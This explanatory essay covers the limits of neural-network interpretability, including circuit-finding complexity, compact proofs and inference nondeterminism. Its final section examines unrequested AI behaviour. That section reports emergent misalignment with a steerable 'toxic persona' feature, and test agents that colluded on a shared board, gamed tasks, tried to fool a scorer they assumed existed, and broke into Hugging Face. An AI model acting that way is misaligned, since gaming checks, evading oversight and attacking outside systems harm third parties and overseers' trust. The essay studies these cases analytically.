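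Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction the test is uninformative. Under their assumptions, some map always makes a given algorithm fit a given network perfectly, if both give the right answers on the task. The two main assumptions are that different inputs leave different activity in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify which inputs the activity came from, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and put in a pattern that produces that answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm, whatever the network does.

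The other assumptions are fairly mild. They require that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. The first of the two main assumptions is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The second main assumption can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

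The researchers also trained such maps on the Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm matched every swap even in untrained models with random weights. A perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

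A flexible map can also hide differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first. A researcher might have concluded that the earlier layers store the comparisons in a more accessible form, but with a flexible map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it. Another algorithm fitted only about half the time with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small.

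The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which seem to give a better test. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's fit rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. However, there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that no linear map can recover, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their inclination towards linear maps.

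Testing on new material also helps. When the researchers trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the fit was poor. This suggests that the map had learned about particular inputs rather than found a general step in the model's computation.

The theorem is a weaker objection to explanations that don't depend on a flexible trained map. Nanda and colleagues described most of their network's middle layer with sines and cosines at a few frequencies. This description has far less capacity than a flexible map to perform the network's computation itself.

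### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what the right circuit would look like, they would still have to find it. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, subsets, which is too many to check one by one. Finding the circuit therefore depends on whether there is a faster method.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the work grows with the cube of the number of neurons, doubling the neurons multiplies the work by eight. If a method has to try every subset of neurons, each extra neuron doubles the work. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also provide polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have tried for decades to solve efficiently.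 Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many searches for circuits are NP-hard in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the MLP parts of a transformer. The NP-hard problems include finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the network's output for one input without the rest of the network. They also include finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activity, when copied from another run, changes the network's answer.

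Finding a small circuit that works for every input is harder still. Anyone can check a circuit proposed for a single input by running it, but checking one that has to work for all inputs may require going through them all. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that seem faithful on a set of test inputs often fail on others.

The usual ways of making a hard problem easier don't help much here. The search remains hard even in networks with only a few layers. If widely held assumptions about computation are correct, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, or find the smallest circuit with high probability. Counting all the circuits that work is also hard. The small network above has six, but no known efficient method could make the same count for a large network.

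Similar results exist for questions about inputs, which *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studied earlier. One such question is which few features of an input are enough to fix the network's decision, whatever the other features are. Adolfi and colleagues proved that answering this is hard even if the network has only one hidden layer.

Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. But this selectivity is much like the tuning that misled Jonas and Kording when they looked for it in a computer chip.

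Another easy search deletes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the last deletion form a working circuit, and the circuit needs the last neuron deleted. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 deletions. But the circuit may include many neurons it doesn't need, and the result depends on the order of deletion. In the four-unit network, deleting P, then Q, then R gives the circuit R and S, while deleting R, then S, then P gives P and Q.

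A popular automated method for finding circuits, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, also removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard versions of the problem. Adolfi and colleagues think it can produce useful results because it is well suited to the easier version, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

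### Does the same apply to brains?

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached a similar conclusion about research that tries to understand cognition by starting from neural circuits. They proved that finding circuits in an abstract model of a biological network would remain computationally hard even if scientists had removed all the usual obstacles, and that approximation would not avoid the difficulty.

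Some neuroscientists apply this complexity argument to the whole attempt to match behaviour with brain activity. Vision scientists can describe how bright a patch of light looks as its contrast rises, and physiologists can describe how a neural circuit's output changes with the same contrast. Reliable correspondences between behaviour and brain measurements have been hard to find, even though one would expect the two curves to correspond. The usual explanations are poor measurements or poor concepts. These neuroscientists suggest that there may instead be so many ways of grouping neural activity that nobody could find the right one, which may make reduction impossible.

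A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. The worm's 302 neurons have 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, subsets, even before considering how their activity changes over time. There are far more ways to order 302 playing cards, yet anyone can sort them quickly by comparing cards, without trying every order. The argument needs a proof that no comparable method exists for brains, but the existing proofs concern simplified networks.

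Biologists also rarely search blindly. Physiologists who studied the barn owl already had Jeffress's scheme, so they did not have to consider every subset of its neurons. With a good hypothesis, researchers can run a feasible test instead of an impossible search. But they may not find one, and the complexity results suggest that no mechanical procedure will always supply one.

Even if nobody can find the right grouping, "reduction is impossible" is true only of the reductionism that promises an explanation.

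### Short proofs and tight bounds

One way to measure how much an explanation of a network achieves is to see whether it shortens a proof about that network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. On average, the 151 networks they trained were right 99.92% of the time.

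The networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number would. If the list is 3, 20, 48 and 50, about 92% of the attention goes to 50, almost all the rest goes to 48, and the network outputs 50. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one list in 7,000.

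Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Running the network on every list gives its exact accuracy but takes the most work. One shorter proof relies on the network's output being based on a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list. Mixing two smaller numbers therefore can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would, so the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs avoid checking even those lists by treating many small numbers alike and assuming the worst about their differences.

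| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The weighted average | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| The whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes about 16 times less work than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The guarantees fall even though the networks' actual accuracy stays the same, because the explanation leaves out details and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left out.

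A small example shows how this assumption weakens a proof. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the correct answer's lead when the last number in the list is even, and 1 when it is odd. Another part subtracts 2 when the number is even, and nothing when it is odd. The lead is always 1. But a proof that treats the parts separately has to add the first part's worst case, 1, to the second's, −2. The total is −1, so the proof can't establish that the network is right, even though the two worst cases can't occur together because one requires an odd number and the other an even one.

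Someone who knows that both parts depend on the last number can combine their effects before looking for the worst case. Gross and colleagues used a method of this kind to raise the guarantee of one short proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of work. They also found that short proofs tended to give better guarantees for the networks that their explanation described more accurately. The guarantee can therefore measure how good an explanation is, which a diagram with labelled boxes can't do.

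The same work revealed a more serious obstacle. The researchers simplified several of a network's weight matrices separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, and the combined error was small too. But the researchers could not explain why the errors didn't build up, so their proof had to assume that they did, and it guaranteed nothing useful.

If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, because most of them cancel. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel in a particular network. If they are right, a network can work reliably even when no compact explanation of why exists.

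*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method to a harder task, in which networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had left much of their structure unexplained. The paper's fuller explanation led to useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of those for which the proof failed turned out to work differently, so the failed proofs were also informative.

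All of these networks are tiny. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), such proofs are hard to use on larger models mainly because people have had to write each one by hand. Automation might reduce the labour, but it would not by itself explain why thousands of small errors cancel.

### Behaviour without a shortcut

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another program that computes the prediction about its own behaviour and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Questions that no general method can answer are called undecidable, but the behaviour of a network is not necessarily undecidable just because the network is complicated.

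Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network can imitate any computer program if its units hold numbers with unlimited precision, so some questions about the future of such a network are undecidable. But the units of artificial networks in actual use have limited precision, and noise makes unlimited precision implausible in neurons.

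A network with limited precision has a limited number of states. If its input stays the same and nothing in it is random, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Someone who ran it for long enough could therefore answer any question about its future. This may be useless in practice, because a network of 100 units that each store 16 bits has 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹, possible states, and it could go through a great many of them before repeating one.

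Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is closer to this practical problem. In the 1980s he proposed that for many systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells that all change at once according to a simple rule.

In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. After 1,024 steps, a cell will be black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. This shortcut works for any number of steps that is a power of two, and other numbers can be built up from those.

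Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of these conditions is met: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random, and no similar shortcut is known. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether one exists for that column. The need for a prize shows how hard it is to prove irreducibility, even for a rule this simple.

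In Rule 30, the starting row is known exactly, and the difficulty is the amount of work needed to compute later rows. This irreducibility differs from the chaos in the rule 4x(1 − x), where anyone who knows the starting number exactly can skip to any later step.

A transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce one token, so the time this takes is predictable. But in a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so there may be no general way to find the thousandth token without first producing the 999 before it.

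We could still know something about the answer in advance. Even in Rule 30, colour spreads by at most one cell per step, so after 100 steps every cell more than 100 places from the starting cell is still white. An irreducible system can have many properties that are easy to predict, and some of them may be the ones people want to know about.

### Are real networks as hard as the worst case?

A proof that a problem is NP-hard means that no efficient method is likely to work for every network. It doesn't establish how many networks are difficult, or whether training ever produces one. The best-known NP-complete problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. It is hard in the worst case, yet programs often solve large practical examples. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several searches for circuits on a single input can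 be converted efficiently into satisfiability problems, so the same programs might work on them. They also proved that no such conversion exists for circuits that have to work on every input, unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong.

Training may also give networks a structure that makes them easier to explain. The networks that learned modular addition had regular waves in their activity, and a researcher who noticed them did not have to search through subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree about the circuit for a behaviour or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the methods might perform badly by looking for small sets of components when the useful structure is of some other kind.

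Gross and colleagues suggest another option, which is to give up on guarantees and estimate what a network typically does instead of assuming the worst about every unexplained error. For the 100 errors above, one would assume that their signs are unrelated and expect a total of about 10. If the signs are related, the estimate will be wrong, but it may still be far more accurate than the guaranteed limit of 100.

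How well testing works depends on the question. Sufficiently rare failures barely affect an estimate of average accuracy, but they matter to someone who wants to know whether a model ever does something. If a model misbehaved on only one in 10²⁰ ten-token prompts, ordinary tests would be unlikely to find the misbehaviour, even though about 10²⁷ of those prompts would cause it.

### A statistical theory of learning

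Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of neural networks need not follow every weight. Physicists, similarly, don't follow every molecule in a gas. They think such a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is already emerging and will describe broad statistics of training and performance. In this theory, accurate predictions about the average case matter more than guarantees about the worst case.

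Researchers can already record everything about training, so on this view the difficulty is complexity. Some evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function like ReLU.

The smallest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which multiply the input one after the other. Suppose the input is 1 and the output should be 2, so training has to make w₁w₂ equal 2. Many pairs of weights would do, including 2 and 1, or 4 and 0.5. If training changes the weights in very small steps, each in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, then

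dw₁/dt = (2 − w₁w₂)w₂

dw₂/dt = (2 − w₁w₂)w₁

apart from a constant that affects only the speed. It follows that w₁² − w₂² never changes, because the changes in the two squares are always equal. If the weights start at 1.75 and 0.25, this difference is 3. At the end the product must be 2 and the difference of squares must still be 3, so the weights must finish at 2 and 1. Anyone can work this out without running the training.

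This shortcut resembles the way physicists use the conservation of energy to find a ball's speed at the bottom of a slope without tracing its path. It also shows why one training method can favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. No calculation this simple works for a large language model. For realistic networks, Simon and colleagues rely more on regularities found by experiment, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training.

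Lillicrap and Kording had doubted that the physics of gases was a good guide to complex networks. Their position is partly compatible with that of Simon and colleagues, because a theory might accurately predict a model's average error but not which facts the model gets wrong, just as an insurer can predict the number of car accidents in a city without knowing who will have them. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory should not aim to describe everything, and they expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability much as physics complements biology.

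The theory avoids the earlier limits mostly because it addresses different questions. Researchers using it don't have to choose between rival circuits or prove anything about every prompt. For the same reason, it would not explain why a particular model answered "Austin" on a particular occasion. It is also far from complete. Simon and colleagues describe current understanding as primitive and say engineers still discover most training methods by trial and error.

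### Useful partial understanding

Other researchers still study the insides of particular models but no longer aim to explain them completely. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular tasks. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved towards the pragmatic approach. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into problems where it could measure progress.

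Such researchers often use a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. One team might train a model to keep a secret and ask another team to discover it. The first team knows the secret, so it can judge whether looking inside the model helped and whether questioning the model would have worked as well. This test doesn't require researchers to find a unique circuit or the smallest one, or to prove a claim about every input.

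The approach also avoids a weakness in much earlier research, where nobody could be sure whether a plausible explanation was useful. But success on the proxy may not carry over to the real problem, because a secret that researchers plant for a test may be easier to find than something a model picks up in ordinary training. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and also warn that a partial or mistaken account can make people too confident.

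A partial explanation is good enough if the missing part doesn't matter, but the explanation alone isn't enough to determine that. Gross and colleagues explained networks that pick the largest number in a list, and they left the order of the numbers out of their explanation. To check that this was safe, they removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, and the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They could be sure of the result because they could run all 16.8 million possible lists. For a language model, researchers have to do this kind of check on a sample of prompts.

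## When an AI system acts unasked, can the cause be found?

Checking what a model does on every possible prompt is impractical, but explaining something it has already done should be easier, because there is only one run to explain. The hard cases are actions nobody asked for. What would count as a spontaneous action is less obvious in a language model than in an animal.

### What "unprompted" can mean

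Strictly speaking, a language model never acts unprompted, because it computes only when a program calls it. Between calls its parameters sit in storage and nothing changes, so it has no counterpart to the fly that keeps turning in a blank arena.

A program can, however, call the model repeatedly and add each output to the next input. Engineers build AI agents this way, usually with tools such as a memory store. In the general equation, the behaviour y becomes part of the input u, as it does in an animal whose movements change what it sees. After many rounds, most of the model's input may be text it generated itself.

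Chance also affects what a model does. The network gives every possible next token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the program takes the token with the highest score. If the second token comes up at a temperature of 1, the random draw explains why it appeared this time, while the weights explain why it had a 27% chance. Programs usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, so anyone who has that number can repeat the draw.

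People who worry about AI systems acting unasked are usually thinking of cases where someone gives a model a task and the model, while working on it, does something the instructions never requested, so the prompt doesn't explain the action.

### Variation without random draws

At a temperature of 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". More differences appeared later, and the most common text occurred only 78 times.

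The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

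Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in the order of addition to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy it is. The software splits long sums differently for groups of different sizes, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds the results as they arrive. But when the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result never changed.

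Most rounding errors have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially bad in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A small difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and how often the model is right.

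This resembles the accumulator model of spontaneous movement, in which a small fluctuation matters only when the system is already near its threshold. The source of a brain's fluctuations is hard to identify, but here the apparent noise was an unmeasured input, other people's requests. Given the same set of requests, the server always produced the same outputs. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that the size of the group no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical. The changed software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a batch of work in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used serving program adopted the method.

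An investigator who has the model, its inputs, its random numbers and software of this kind can therefore replay an unexpected action exactly, but still has to explain it.

### Models left to themselves

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models into a loop with no task. After each response, a program called the model again with the full history. The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

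| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 designed a search algorithm based on ant trails, with a repellent scent to mark bad routes. In one experiment, Gemini wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle.

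The instructions are an obvious possible cause. They included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but they also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration", existing in cycles and having lasting memories. So they had already raised the subject for any agent that went on to write about its own existence. But all six models received these instructions, so they can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy. For three of the six models, all three runs matched. If the 18 results were shuffled at random among the models, any given model's runs would all match only about one time in eleven.

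The models probably account for most of that difference, although their settings also varied slightly. The temperatures were all between 0 and 0.2, which would make repeated runs of one model more alike. Grok 4 still produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0. The operator's replies or the rounding differences described above could have caused this.

Szeider thinks the patterns come from the models' training data and architecture, not from self-awareness. That is very likely true, but it explains little, because it would be equally true of almost anything a model did. A better explanation would identify which part of the training made Opus 4.1 write philosophy, and predict what it would do without that part.

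Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a document about the model's testing and risks) reports a stronger pattern, which appeared when the company connected two copies of the model. The copies exchanged messages and were given a minimal instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of this length, 96 times on average. A researcher who ran such experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed the same course.

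Anthropic said that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. It called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tended towards from different starting points, but the name doesn't explain why this happened.

Feedback may be part of the explanation. The two copies form a loop like the two-unit circuit, in which activity died away or grew depending on the strength of the connections. If each reply contains 10% more of some theme than the message before it, the theme will be about 17 times as prominent after 30 turns. If each reply contains 10% less, only about 4% of the theme will remain. A tendency too slight for anyone to notice in one reply could therefore take over a long conversation. This is only a guess, but it fits one of Anthropic's other results. When the copies could end the conversation at any point, they stopped after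 about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and expressing gratitude but before the later stages. The extreme endings therefore depended partly on a program that kept calling the models.

But the invitation to talk freely wasn't necessary. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. The set-up also produces different results with different Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests in which each model had 200 conversations with itself. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and about 35% of Opus 4's, while Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was merely performing. (The 35% counts only each conversation's main topic, so it doesn't contradict the earlier figure.) Something in the training must account for these differences,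 but comparing conversations can't identify what it is.

Asking the models is not a reliable way to find the cause, because their answers are also behaviour that needs explaining. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 its conversations and asked for an interpretation, its replies included expressions of surprise at the content and claims to connect with much of it. Szeider had the models rate, from 1 to 10, how much inner experience each agent had, and one model could give an agent's record a 1 while another gave the same record a 9.

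### A case traced inside the network

Researchers produced the best-understood example of unrequested behaviour on purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning the holes. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers, it made claims such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

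They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model gave almost no such answers. The answers therefore depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming someone who had asked for help, not on the code alone.

Later that year, researchers at OpenAI looked for the change inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into features, to compare the features before and after the extra training. Several had become more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the most influential of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

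They tested whether it was a cause by changing the network's activity while it ran:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity of one layer, v is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets how much of it to add. A positive α made the original model give malicious answers, and a negative α made the misaligned model give fewer of them. The feature also helped predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misalignment.

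This explains how training on one narrow task could affect answers about everything else. The network already had a feature for a kind of character, and the new examples made that feature more active, whatever the subject. The explanation also predicts what will happen when someone raises or lowers the feature's activity.

This explanation is still incomplete because it doesn't establish why training strengthened a general character instead of teaching the model only to write bad code. Perhaps a single shift towards that character improved the fit to all 6,000 examples at once, and was easier to learn than a rule that applies only to code. The explanation also doesn't show why one answer was malicious when most were not. Artificially adding a feature can, like electrical stimulation of the brain, produce a behaviour by a different route from the usual one, but this is less of a concern here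 because subtracting the feature also worked.

The researchers had the large advantages of knowing which training had caused the behaviour and having a copy of the model from before it. Nobody has a similar pair of models for Claude's conversations about cosmic unity, because nobody knows which part of the training to leave out.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a target program through a particular weakness. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

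OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

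METR explains the attack through the agents' situation, beliefs and goals. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. One agent with such a task left a message asking for ideas, and others found it. Together they worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how the scorer worked. The assumption was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their answers.

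This is the same kind of explanation as Pylyshyn's account of the pedestrian who dials an emergency number, which refers to what people know and intend rather than to their neurons. It also shows that the attack was less spontaneous than it first appeared, because messages from other agents triggered most of the agents, and the first had an impossible task.

The evidence came from logs, not from weights or features. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. These records are strong evidence of what the agents did. The investigators looked for the agents that had written a random sample of 100 messages, and the results suggested that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained records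 that agents had faked, but those METR found were small, obvious tests.

The evidence about motives is weaker. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR couldn't rule out that they had been deceptive. They examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Even if all the labels are right, most agents had several motives and may not have acted on all of them.

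It is also unclear how much a model's written reasoning reveals about why it acted. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, although its internal features showed that it had used a different one. A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before acting and it becomes part of the input for the next step. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Those words could have affected what came next, but they may leave out other influences, such as a trained tendency to go along with other agents.

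One could test METR's explanation by running the agents again and telling them truthfully that no scorer would read their records. If the explanation is right, far fewer should attack Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't do this for about 95% of the agents, because those ran on an internal research model that the investigators had no access to. They had only the model's past output.

The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from the message board, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months. OpenAI's earlier method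 of comparing a model's features before and after training might help answer this, but it would require access to the model. OpenAI says that after the attack it deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it.
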